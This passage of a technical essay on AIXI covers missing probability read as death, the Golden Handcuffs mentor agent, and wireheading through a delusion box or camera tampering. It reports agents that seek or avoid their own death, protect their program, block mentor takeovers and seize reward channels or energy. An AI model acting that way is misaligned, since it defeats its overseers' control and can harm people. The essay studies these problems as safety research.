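Suppose only two programs fit the history. Program A has a weight of 0.8 and will print another percept, while program B has a weight of 0.2 and will print nothing more. The probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to 0.8, so the loss is 0.2. If another percept arrives, it rules out B.

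The loss of $\xi$ is never exactly zero, because for every history, some program reproduces it and then stops. Such a program has more weight if the cycle at which it stops is easy to describe, as $2^{1000}$ is.

AIXI's recursive formula counts every reward that the agent receives before the percepts stop. The unfolded formula counts only histories that reach the horizon, so if the percepts stop one cycle early, none of the agent's earlier rewards count. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike describes the resulting value as conditional on surviving forever. The recursive formula is more sensible here, and the values below all use it.

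### Missing probability as death

Martin and colleagues interpret the loss as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die, meaning that it will receive no more percepts and take no more actions. A policy picks each action based on a history that ends in a percept, so if no percept arrives, there is no next action. Semimeasures can express any sequence of death probabilities.

Death could also be a permanent state in which the agent always receives the same percept, whatever it does. To compare the two, Martin and colleagues take any environment $\mu$ and construct a second environment, $\mu'$, with an additional "death percept" that has a reward of 0. All ordinary percepts keep their probabilities, and the death percept gets the probability that was missing in $\mu$. Once it has appeared, it repeats forever. The probabilities in $\mu'$ always add up to 1, but every policy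 has the same value in both environments because the death percept adds nothing to the expected reward.

AIXI therefore acts as if death paid a reward of 0 in every cycle, although no symbol in its equation stands for this number. Whether 0 is good or bad depends on the other rewards. Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment makes this easy to calculate. Action 1 always brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise the interaction ends at once. The reward in cycle $t$ has the weight $2^{-t}$. An agent that always takes action 1 gets

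$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots=1$$

An agent that always takes action 2 receives a percept in cycle $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, so its value is

$$\sum_{t\ge1}2\cdot2^{-t}\cdot2^{-t}=2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\dots\right)=\tfrac23$$

The safe policy is better. Subtracting 2 from every reward changes this, because action 1 then brings −1 and action 2 brings 0 if the agent survives. The safe policy is now worth −1 and the dangerous one 0, so an agent that knows this environment will choose action 2 until it dies.

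If histories never broke off, subtracting a constant $c$ from all rewards would leave the ranking of policies unchanged. In the perilous environment, it lowers the value of the safe policy by $c$ but that of the dangerous policy by only $c/3$, because on average only a third of the total weight falls on cycles that the agent lives to see. The agent therefore switches to the dangerous policy once $c$ exceeds 1/2. If $c$ is 0.6, for example, the two rewards are still positive, at 0.4 and 1.4, but the safe policy is worth 0.4 and the dangerous one about 0.47.

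Martin and colleagues prove two results about actions that cause certain, immediate death, assuming that the agent knows its environment and that at least one of its actions has a nonzero value. If no reward is negative, the agent never takes a fatal action. If all rewards are negative, it takes one whenever it can. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1, as they usually do, and the best when they range from −1 to 0. In this sense, the reward range determines how strongly the agent is driven to preserve itself, so the range is one of AIXI's value judgements. The result for nonnegative rewards doesn't extend to actions that only risk death, as the rewards of 0.4 and 1.4 show.

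A general utility function brings the hidden zero into the open, because it can assign any value to a finite history. Suppose the designer counts each missing cycle as a reward of $d$. In the perilous environment with its original rewards, two thirds of the weight falls on missing cycles if the agent always takes action 2, so this policy is worth

$$\tfrac23+\tfrac23d$$

It beats the safe policy if $d$ is greater than 1/2. The designer can't determine from percepts what $d$ should be, since by definition none arrive in those cycles.

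Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the reward range as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough, instead of improving itself until it became a threat. Unlike other proposed tripwires, this one needs no explicit condition that the agent must not violate, which a sufficiently intelligent agent might find a way around. But Martin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent bent on its own destruction is also dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end itself is a difficult design problem. The equation rewards such an agent only for ending its percepts, regardless of what else it destroys.

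### What AIXI learns by surviving

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate its risk of death, and it can do so only while it is alive. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment $\mu$ with a safe counterpart, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which rescales the probabilities so that none is missing:

$$\mu_{\text{norm}}(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\sum_{e}\mu(e\mid h_{<t}a_t)}$$

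Ray Solomonoff introduced this normalisation. Every percept is at least as probable in $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ as in $\mu$, so no percept can raise the weight of the risky environment $\mu$ relative to the safe environment $\mu_{\text{norm}}$. Each time the agent survives a real risk, the relative weight of $\mu$ falls.

Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of dying in every cycle and starts with equal weights on $\mu$ and $\mu_{\text{norm}}$. After it has survived 20 cycles, the weight on $\mu$ is $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, times the weight on $\mu_{\text{norm}}$. The agent then gives the risky environment a probability of about 11% and estimates its chance of dying in the next cycle at about 1.1%, a ninth of the true figure. Martin and colleagues prove that, for any computable environment, the death probability that AIXI assigns to the actions it actually takes approaches zero, however high the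 true risk is. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from that. They compare this to an observation selection effect, in which evidence is biased because only certain observers are around to collect it.

The agent is applying Bayes' rule correctly. If a large number of such agents start out, half of them in each environment, only 12% of those in the risky environment are still alive after 20 cycles. They make up about 11% of all survivors, which matches the probability each survivor assigns to being in the risky environment. But the survivors in the risky environment will be less careful than an agent that knew the risk, and increasingly so the longer they survive.

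The result covers only the actions that the agent takes. In another example from Martin and colleagues, one action is perfectly safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its experience gives it no evidence that jumping is harmless rather than fatal. It may therefore become certain that it will not die while still believing that jumping could kill it.

This analysis assumes that missing percepts mean death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a risk of death, and each might occur without the other. If a robot falls into a shredder, a simple continuation of its percepts is a black camera image and a reward of 0 forever. That history never breaks off, even though the robot has been destroyed. Conversely, a program that stops after cycle $2^{1000}$ contributes to the loss in the next cycle even if nothing threatens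 the robot at that time.

### Missing probability as ignorance

One can also regard a program that stops as a predictor that has run out of predictions while the history continues. Its missing probability then belongs to continuations of the history, but the agent's beliefs don't determine which ones. Wyeth and Hutter propose to represent this with imprecise probability, which replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them, called a credal set, when the evidence doesn't single one out.

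As a small example, suppose the next percept will be a bell with probability 0.5 or a buzzer with probability 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 is missing. The credal set contains every way of dividing the 0.2 between them, so the probability of the bell lies between 0.5 and 0.7. If the bell is worth 1 and the buzzer 3, the expected utility depends on what the agent does with the missing probability:

| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Expected utility |
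|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.4 |
| Worst distribution in the credal set | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 |
| Normalisation | 1.4 / 0.8 = 1.75 |
| Best distribution in the credal set | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 |

Complete histories need more care. Suppose a policy has fixed the actions. A semimeasure $\nu$ then gives the probability that the history begins in a certain way, but an average over complete histories requires a probability for every set of them that might matter. Wyeth and Hutter's extension theorem supplies these probabilities. It states that exactly one probability distribution $P$ over finite and infinite histories matches $\nu$ if one reads the loss as the chance that the history ends. For each finite history $h$, the probability that the history ends exactly there is

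$$P(h)=\nu(h)-\sum_{ae}\nu(hae)$$

where the sum covers every possible next cycle. In their example, a semimeasure on bits gives the empty string a probability of 1 and every string of $n\ge1$ bits a probability of $2^{-n-1}$. The strings "0" and "1" have a probability of 1/4 each, so half the probability is missing before the first bit, and none is missing later. $P$ therefore describes a device that prints nothing with probability 1/2 and otherwise prints fair coin flips forever. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) draws samples from semimeasures in the same way. The procedure adds one symbol at a time with the probabilities that the semimeasure gives, and when the missing probability comes up, it returns the string as finished.

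An agent that reads the loss as death averages its utility over $P$, including the finite histories. To read the loss as ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter extend $\nu$ to sets $S$ of infinite histories. The loss at $h$ counts towards $S$ only if every infinite continuation of $h$ belongs to $S$:

$$\nu(S)=P(S)+\sum_{h\,:\,\text{all continuations in }S}P(h)$$

This makes $\nu(S)$ the guaranteed probability of $S$, whatever the missing predictions would have been. The credal set, which Wyeth and Hutter call the core, contains every probability distribution $p$ on infinite histories with $p(S)\ge\nu(S)$ for all $S$. In the bit example, the missing half of the probability could go to fair coin flips, to an endless string of zeros, or to anything else.

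The probabilities that $\nu$ gives to separate sets can add up to less than the probability of their union, so an ordinary expectation isn't available. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s. For a nonnegative utility function it is

$$\oint u\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty\nu(u\ge b)\,db$$

The formula asks, for every level $b$, how probable it is that the utility is at least $b$, and adds up the answers. In the example with the bell, the utility is certain to be at least 1, so the levels from 0 to 1 contribute 1. The levels from 1 to 3 have the buzzer's guaranteed probability of 0.3 and contribute 0.6. The total of 1.6 is the worst expectation in the credal set, and a theorem by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler implies that this is no coincidence. For bounded utility functions and the semimeasures used here,

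$$\oint u\,d\nu=\min_{p\in\text{Core}(\nu)}\int u\,dp$$

The agent picks the policy for which this minimum is highest, which is a max-min rule.

Wyeth and Hutter also show that the Choquet integral equals an ordinary expectation over $P$ if each finite history is assigned the infimum of its continuations' utilities, which is roughly the utility of its worst continuation. The max-min agent therefore still maximises expected utility in the sense of von Neumann and Morgenstern, once finite histories count as outcomes. The death reading is more general because under it the designer can give a finite history any value, not just that of its worst continuation.

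### When the two readings agree

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards equals AIXI's recursive value function if the set of possible rewards is finite, includes 0, and has no negative values. The worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 in every remaining cycle, as death does. Someone watching standard AIXI avoid a risk therefore can't tell whether it expects to die or expects the worst from a future it can't predict.

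The rewards in the perilous environment are 1 and 2, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the readings lead to different actions. An agent that reads the loss as ignorance assigns every missing cycle the lowest possible reward, 1. The dangerous policy is then worth $\frac23+\frac23=\frac43$, more than the safe policy's 1.

| Possible rewards | Reading | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
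| 1, 2 | Death | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| −1, 0 | Death | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | Ignorance | 1 | 4/3 | 2 |
| −1, 0 | Ignorance | −1 | −2/3 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2 | Ignorance | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |

Under the ignorance reading, subtracting 2 from every reward lowers both values by 2 and leaves the choice unchanged. The same holds for any constant shift, because the worst possible reward shifts too. But in the bottom row, merely listing 0 as a possible reward makes the agent switch to action 1, although this environment never gives that reward. This is a new weakness, since the agent's caution now depends on the lowest reward the designer allows for, whereas under the death reading it depends on where the designer puts zero.

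The pessimistic rule favours the dangerous action here because it takes the worst case only over the ways the history could continue, and with rewards of 1 and 2 even the worst continuation is as good as the safe policy. If "the interaction ends" means that the robot is destroyed, the rule leads to a bad choice.

### A small gain in computability

The Choquet integral has the technical advantage that a program can approximate the agent's value from below if the semimeasure and a continuous utility function can also be approximated from below. That is, the program can output a rising series of estimates that approach the true value. Wyeth and Hutter show this for both the agent's value and the value of the best policy.

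This is because the program can begin by assigning all the probability to the worst outcomes. As it runs the environments for longer, it finds more percepts, and some of the probability moves to outcomes that are at least as good, so its estimate never has to fall. Under the death reading, this can fail if rewards are negative. If the agent receives a reward of −1 in every cycle it is alive, the estimate falls each time the program finds that the percepts continue with a higher probability than it had found so far. If some rewards are positive and others negative, the estimate can move in either direction.

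In practice the gain is slight. The program can't compute how close its estimate is to the true value, so it still can't reliably identify the better of two policies. Ease of approximation is also a weak basis for deciding how much an agent should value its own survival.

### Is pessimism justified?

Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that ignorance by itself justifies pessimism. The credal set contains every distribution compatible with the agent's beliefs, and an optimist could use the best of them just as consistently. In the perilous environment, this would raise the value of the dangerous policy to 2. They suggest that it may be better to look for a normalisation with a philosophical justification.

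Solomonoff's normalisation is the most common proposal. Applied to $\xi$, it ignores the hypotheses that make no prediction in the current cycle and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. This does not harm forecasting. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) points out that normalisation never lowers the probability of a string, so Solomonoff's theorem about the accuracy of his predictor also applies to the normalised version.

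The difficulty is that there are several ways to normalise. The same paper describes a mixture that leaves out every program that doesn't go on forever, along with any predictions the program makes before it stops. Dividing by a single constant then makes the probabilities add up to 1, but identifying which programs to leave out again runs into the halting problem. *Learning Universal Predictors* considers fixing a length $n$ and dividing by the total weight of all strings of that length. The probability of a short string then depends on $n$, even though $n$ has nothing to do with the string. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) accepts that Solomonoff's choice is not the only one but calls it the most attractive, philosophically and technically.

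*Solomonoff induction* (2026) raises a different objection to normalisation. A program can approximate the original mixture from below, but the normalised mixture is only limit-computable. Anyone who accepts a limit-computable predictor has to explain why they don't instead mix all the limit-computable probability distributions, which would avoid semimeasures.

Normalisation has a more practical drawback for an agent, because an agent can choose actions that lead to missing probability. In the perilous environment, the normalised value of the dangerous policy is 2, since every percept that arrives after action 2 has a reward of 2. It would still be 2 if action 2 ended the interaction 99.9% of the time, so an agent that normalises ignores the risk. This is reasonable if the missing probability is only a flaw in the predictors, but disastrous if it is the probability that the agent is destroyed.

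### The Golden Handcuffs agent

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) keeps ordinary expected value as its decision rule and makes the agent pessimistic by widening the range of rewards it considers possible. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs $\xi$ also include environments with rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. An agent that has received rewards close to 1 for a long time could therefore lose much more than it could gain by trying something new.

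Suppose $L$ is 99 and the agent is sure to receive a reward of 0.9 per cycle if it carries on as before. A new scheme would bring 1 per cycle, but the agent assigns a 0.1% probability to its leading to −99 in every cycle from then on. The scheme is worth $0.999\times1-0.001\times99=0.9$, so the risk cancels the gain of 0.1. If the worst possible reward were 0, the scheme would be worth 0.999 and the agent would adopt it.

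Ebtekar and Cohen address two problems. An agent that is certain to learn the best policy in every environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, even those that destroy it. And an agent that finds the best policy may earn its rewards in ways its designers never intended. Both dangers are greatest in unfamiliar situations, so the agent should leave these to one or more mentors, which can be human operators or AI policies that the designers trust.

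The agent normally follows $\pi^*_\xi$, the policy that maximises expected reward under its beliefs. It discounts rewards geometrically and scales its values so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. A mentor takes over in two cases:

- If $V^*_\xi(h_{<t})\le-1$, a mentor chooses the action in this cycle.
- With probability $t^{-1/3}$, the agent picks a mentor at random and follows it for about $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ cycles.

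The low value in the first case indicates that the agent can no longer rule out very bad rewards. The random periods let it learn from the mentors without exploring on its own. They become rarer but longer as the agent ages, because a mentor's strategy may yield rewards only after some time. With $\gamma=0.95$, an agent in cycle 1,000,000 has a 1% chance of beginning such a period, which lasts about 46 cycles.

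This design makes the value of a history that breaks off less important. Ebtekar and Cohen count missing rewards as 0 for simplicity, and they expect their results to hold for any other number between $-L$ and 1, and for normalisation. They mention a version in which the agent considers only rewards from 0 to 1 possible but counts missing ones as $-L$. This version is an instance of the Choquet integral.

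#### Performance compared with the mentors

The capability theorem compares the agent with its best mentor, starting from the same history. It counts the cycles, among the first $T$, in which switching to the best mentor would raise the true expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more. For every $\varepsilon>0$, the expected number of these cycles grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$, so for small $\varepsilon$ their share of all cycles approaches zero. The theorem excludes mentors whom the agent picks less often than a certain threshold, but the threshold falls as $T$ grows, so every mentor is eventually included.

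The proof assumes that the true environment is one of the hypotheses in $\xi$, that it never stops producing percepts, and that it never gives a negative reward. The comparison also starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has already put itself where no mentor could earn much reward has no shortfall there.

Ebtekar and Cohen also limit how often a mentor has to step in because the value is too low. The expected number of such cycles, over an endless life, is at most

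$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac1{w_\mu}$$

where $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment. With $L=99$, $\gamma=0.95$ and a weight of $2^{-100}$, this comes to about 137,000 cycles. The discount is important for this result. Confidence that no future reward will ever be negative can grow more slowly than any computable function, but the agent becomes confident about the near future much sooner, and with a discount the near future matters most.

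The random periods take up a larger share of the time at first. For $\gamma=0.95$, Ebtekar and Cohen's bound limits them to about 10% of the first billion cycles and 1.4% of the first trillion.

#### Why the agent leaves new events to a mentor

The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that a program can recognise from the agent's history and latest action, and $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest such program. If $L$ is large enough, the reward-maximising policy will never be the first to trigger $E$.

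1. Among the agent's hypotheses are environments that copy an ordinary environment until $E$ happens for the first time and then pay $-L$ forever. Describing when the rewards change takes only about $K(E)$ additional bits.
2. As long as $E$ has not happened, these environments predict the same percepts as the ones they copy, so no evidence counts against them. When $E$ happens, the agent gives a probability of at least $2^{-K(E)-c}$, for some constant $c$, to receiving $-L$ from then on.
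3. If this probability is $p$, the agent's value is at most $1-(L+1)p$. It falls to −1 or below once $p$ reaches $2/(L+1)$, which is 2% for $L=99$.
4. The reward-maximising policy acts only while its value is above −1, and its best action has the same value. So it can't choose an action that triggers $E$ and pushes the value down to −1.

The precise condition is $L\ge2^{K(E)+C}$, where the constant $C$ doesn't depend on the event $E$. As with the dogmatic prior, a hypothesis about hell that the agent never tests controls what it does. Ebtekar and Cohen use this to restrict the agent to what has already happened.

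The protection continues after a mentor first triggers the event $E$. If $L$ is 100 times the required minimum, the reward-maximising policy can't trigger $E$ until at least its tenth occurrence. If $E$ first happens without any action by this policy, a mentor takes over immediately and can take precautions, such as shutting the agent down.

An earlier agent by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2020) used a related idea but took the worst case over several models of the world. Its safety bound weakened as the true environment became more complex, and the theory didn't show how fast the agent's performance would reach its mentor's. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is simpler and has better guarantees in both respects.

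#### The cost of a large L

The required $L$ doubles with every additional bit in the description of $E$. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, $L$ is at least $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times a constant. The bound on how often a mentor has to step in is proportional to $L$, so for such an event it exceeds the number of cycles any real agent will run. The actual number of interventions may be far lower, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will ever act mostly on its own. Many of the events people most want to prevent, such as serious harm to someone, may need much longer descriptions. Ebtekar and Cohen say that only experiments can show whether designers can find a good balance between performance and safety. The agent they analyse is uncomputable, so the experiments would have to use an approximation.

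The agent also treats good and bad surprises alike, so it will avoid an achievement that is easy to describe but beyond every mentor, just as it avoids a disaster. More capable or adventurous mentors would help, but only if the designers can establish that they are safe. Even a careful mentor may do something harmful when it takes over in the middle of a situation that another policy created.

Handing control to a mentor could also give the agent an incentive to prevent the handover. Ebtekar and Cohen reduce this problem by having the reward-maximising policy plan as if no mentor would ever take over, which removes the expected benefit of preventing a takeover. They compare this to an agent that plans as if its off switch did nothing and therefore has no reason to protect or disable the switch. The agent could still build a successor without these constraints, which a mentor might be unable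 to stop.

The theorem covers only events $E$ that a program can recognise from the agent's actions and percepts. It does not cover harm that the agent causes but that its actions and percepts do not reveal.

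## Making the utility function refer to the world behind the percepts

Percepts can hide harm, and they can also show a success that never happened. A utility function on percepts values a false success as highly as a real one. Suppose a designer wants an agent to keep a lamp lit and lets it watch the lamp through a camera. Each cycle in which the image shows a lit lamp has a utility of 1. A photograph of a lit lamp in front of the camera then yields the same utility as a lit lamp, and the agent will choose the photograph if it is easier to maintain or more reliable.

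Researchers call this wireheading, after a 1954 experiment that Hibbard recounts, in which rats neglected eating to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so wouldn't do what its users were trying to train it to do. The delusion box is a device that gave this argument a more mathematical form.

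### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau use one hypothetical device to represent every shortcut of this kind. The agent's action has two parts, $a_t=(d_t,a'_t)$. The part $a'_t$ acts on the inner environment, which is the world the designers care about, and the inner environment returns a percept $e'_t$. The part $d_t$ is a program that the delusion box applies to this percept before the agent receives it:

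$$e_t=d_t(e'_t)$$

At first, the program passes on every percept unchanged. The inner environment can't read $d_t$, so nothing in it can react to the agent's use of the box. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to consider the box probable enough for their arguments.

A reward-seeking agent such as AIXI can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the existence of the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects per cycle if a box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per cycle. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, since no world without a box can pay more than 1. The agent therefore switches to the box at the latest when

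$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With an ordinary reward of 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. At $P=0.7$, the box is worth at least 0.70 and the alternative at most 0.72, so these bounds don't determine which the agent chooses. At $P=0.75$, the box is worth at least 0.75 and the alternative at most 0.70, so the agent uses the box. Raising the ordinary reward to 0.9 only delays the switch, by raising the threshold to 0.91.

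These bounds are deliberately unfavourable to the box, because they assume that the agent earns nothing from a failed attempt and would earn the maximum from honest work in a world without a box. If the agent expects 0.6 from honest work in either kind of world, the threshold falls to 0.6. If $d_t$ also has no effect in a world without a box, the agent still expects 0.6 after a failed attempt, so trying the box is worth $P+0.6(1-P)$, which is more than 0.6 for any positive $P$.

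The goal-seeking agent recognises success only by its percepts, and each cycle of delay halves the value of success. If the box can produce the right percepts in $k$ cycles and actually reaching the goal takes $l$ cycles, the agent prefers the box once the probability $P$ it gives the box exceeds $2^{k-l}$. For a goal that takes five cycles to reach and one to fake, that threshold is only 1/16.

The prediction-seeking agent can program the box to show something trivial to predict, such as an endless row of zeros. A universal predictor makes roughly $\log_2(1/w)$ errors before it settles on a hypothesis of weight $w$. If the true world has a weight of $2^{-1000}$ and all worlds with a box have a combined weight of $2^{-20}$, the agent will be convinced the box exists after about 20 errors, long before it has learned how the rest of the world works. From then on, looking at the real world can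 only lower its score.

The reward-seeking agent needs to change only its reward and can keep observing the world, but the other two have to replace their observations, which blinds them to it. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use and find the blinded agents more like drug users.

They present their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, and Hibbard agrees that the arguments are incomplete although they look formal. The results depend heavily on the assumption about exploration. An agent learns about the box by trying actions, and AIXI with a dogmatic prior might never try the right ones. The argument about prediction also relies on the rule of thumb that each error rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses by weight. The result for reward-seeking agents is the most secure, because only arithmetic remains once the agent considers the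 box probable.

The agents so far are immortal, so they lose nothing by using the box. Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can overwrite the agent's program. In their simplest case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. A reward-seeking agent that knows this environment gets a reward of 1 in each cycle in which its program is intact and 0 otherwise, so it behaves like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its program. The goal-seeking agent may first look for a safe place and then use the box. The prediction-seeking agent has to observe the world to spot threats, but doing so leads to prediction errors.

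### Would an agent find such a shortcut by itself?

Ring and Orseau assumed that the environment contains the box. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in a 2022 paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, that the usual ways of giving rewards already create the same opportunity. They imagine a display that correctly shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward.

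Two hypotheses fit the agent's history equally well. On the display model, the reward is the number on the display. On the camera model, it is the number the camera sees. So far these numbers have always been the same. In an interview about the paper, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
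2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of information into account.
3. It has no strong built-in bias that makes the display model far more plausible than the camera model.
4. Testing the two models costs it little.
5. Its actions are varied enough that some course of action would give it lasting control over its reward.
6. It can probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

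Under the first four assumptions, the agent will run a test, such as holding a sheet of paper with a different number between the display and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the display model, and the agent maximises the number in front of the camera from then on. The last two assumptions make this dangerous, as Cohen and Hutter explain in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. However safe the camera is, more energy can always reduce the remaining risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or human interference, so the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth and win.

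Whether the test is worthwhile depends on numbers that a designer partly controls. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.6 per cycle, could receive 1 per cycle by controlling the camera if the camera model is right, and would lose one cycle's reward by testing. If it gives the camera model a probability of 10%, the test gains an expected 0.04 for each remaining cycle, so it is worthwhile if more than 15 cycles remain. For AIXI, the probability comes from program lengths. If the camera model takes 30 more bits to describe than the display model, its probability is about one in a billion, and the test is worthwhile only if more than 1.6 billion cycles remain. An undiscounted agent with Hutter's lifetime of $2^{32}$ cycles would run it. With a geometric discount of $\gamma=0.95$, all the cycles after the test together count for only as much as 19 undiscounted cycles, and the agent tests only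 if the probability of the camera model is above about 8%.

### Objections to the six assumptions

Cohen describes cases in which the assumptions fail. The third fails for a chess program, because the hypothesis that winning brings reward is much simpler than one that includes the Earth, a computer and some way of tampering with it. A program that plans rationally would spend no time on the more complex hypothesis.

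The interviewers asked whether designers could teach every agent the same bias, perhaps by covering the camera a few times during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. Cohen answered that a slightly longer camera model would fit this too, one in which the reward is the number the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Enough such complications might make the camera model so long that the agent ignores it, and he would like to see people investigate that.

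The fourth assumption fails for an agent with a short horizon, although an agent that counts only the next hour's rewards might try to stop the clock. The fifth could fail if the designers shut the agent in with its operator and let it count only the rewards it receives before the operator leaves. The second fails for the agent that Cohen and Hutter designed in 2020, whose pessimism makes untried actions unattractive. Each remedy changes a part of AIXI that already hid a value judgement, either the horizon or the use of a plain expectation.

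Alex Turner raises a different objection in his post *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that training selects systems that earned high rewards but need not produce systems that care about reward. Evolution, for example, selected people for leaving descendants, but few people think in those terms. Cohen replied on the podcast Hear This Idea that an agent which has to work out new tasks as they arise must treat some observations as evidence about its goal, whatever those observations are called, and that it can tamper with them. He also considers evolution a slow and crude optimiser that can test a strategy only by trying it on real people. A training algorithm with a model of the world can test strategies in situations that have never occurred.

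The reply is convincing for systems that keep learning what to do while they act. It applies less to systems with one fixed task, and Cohen concedes that the goal of such a system may simply be to win at chess. None of this solves the problem for AIXI, whose equation maximises reward by definition.

### Computing utility from a model of the world

Hibbard proposes to calculate utility in two steps. First, the agent infers the most probable model of its environment from its history:

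$$\hat\nu=\arg\max_\nu\;w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})$$

The candidates are finite probabilistic programs with internal states, which can represent parts of the world that the agent doesn't observe. Let $z$ be a possible history of these internal states. In the second step, the agent averages over everything that may have happened inside the model:

$$u(h_{1:t})=\sum_z P(z\mid h_{1:t},\hat\nu)\;u_{\hat\nu}(h_{1:t},z)$$

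The utility function $u_{\hat\nu}$ expresses the designer's values by assigning a number to what happened in the modelled world as well as to what the agent saw.

One of Hibbard's two examples amounts to a guessing game with a switch. The switch keeps its position for four cycles and then moves to a random one. In every cycle the agent guesses the next position, and its utility is 1 if the guess matches the switch. The agent can see the switch, but it can also override its view with any picture. An agent that never overrides its view knows the next position in three cycles out of four and has an even chance of guessing it in the fourth, so it averages 0.875. An agent that always overrides its view can only guess, so it averages 0.5. The utility-maximizing agent therefore leaves its view alone. If utility depended instead on whether the guess matched the picture, the agent would choose a picture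 to match its guess and score 1 every time.

Hibbard demonstrates this with examples but doesn't prove it for a whole class of agents. In both examples, the agent can't influence the hidden variables and only has to guess one of them, so it earns utility by observing accurately. He notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything. It then has no particular reason to avoid the box and no reason to use it. The agent with the lamp is protected for a different reason, which is that in an accurate model, putting a photograph in front of the camera doesn't light the lamp.

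Mennen's post of December 2012 avoids choosing a single model. A program $q$ and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens in that program's world, so he makes these two the input to the utility function. In AIXI's equation, the rewards stand outside the sum over programs, because every program in that sum prints the same percepts and therefore the same rewards. Moving them inside changes nothing, and once they are inside, any function of the program can take their place:

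$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}u(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

To value a future, $u$ can run $q$ with the agent's actions and check at any point in the computation whether the lamp is lit. Mennen assumes that $u$ is bounded, since the sum might otherwise diverge. He concludes that this agent is in no danger of wireheading, but that is true only if $u$ depends on the right parts of the computation. If $u$ adds up the rewards that $q$ outputs, the agent is AIXI again.

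### Two worlds with the same percepts

These agents differ when two programs print the same percepts whatever the agent does. Suppose one cycle is left and the agent can press L or R. Program A has a weight of 0.8 and program B 0.2. In world A, L lights the lamp. In world B, L floods the cellar, and the camera feed is a recording that responds to the buttons. R changes nothing in either world. In both worlds, the agent sees a lit lamp and gets a reward of 1 after L, and sees a dark lamp and gets a reward of 0 after R. The designer values the lit lamp at 10, no change at 9 and the flood at 0.

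| Action | Utility in A (0.8) | Utility in B (0.2) | AIXI: reward | Hibbard: best model only | Mennen: average over programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| R | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Choice | | | L | L | R |

AIXI presses L for the reward. An agent that uses Hibbard's formula also presses L, because it bases its utility on A alone and disregards a 20% risk of a flood. Mennen's agent takes the risk into account and presses R.

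Hibbard's agent would press R too if a single probabilistic model contained both possibilities as internal states, because his second formula averages over those states. Its choice therefore depends on whether the uncertainty is between two models or within one, which is an odd basis for a decision about a cellar.

Mennen's average also has a drawback. His agent presses L only if the weight of B is below 0.1, and no percept can change that weight, because A and B always make the same predictions. Shifting weight between two such worlds makes no difference to an agent with AIXI's rewards, but it can change which action Mennen's agent takes. The choice of prior therefore becomes a lasting value judgement about worlds that no evidence can distinguish.

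### Finding the lamp in an arbitrary program

In the table, someone had already located the lamp and the cellar in both programs. But a real program consists of instructions and unlabelled bits in memory, and the designer can't inspect a model that the agent hasn't learned yet.

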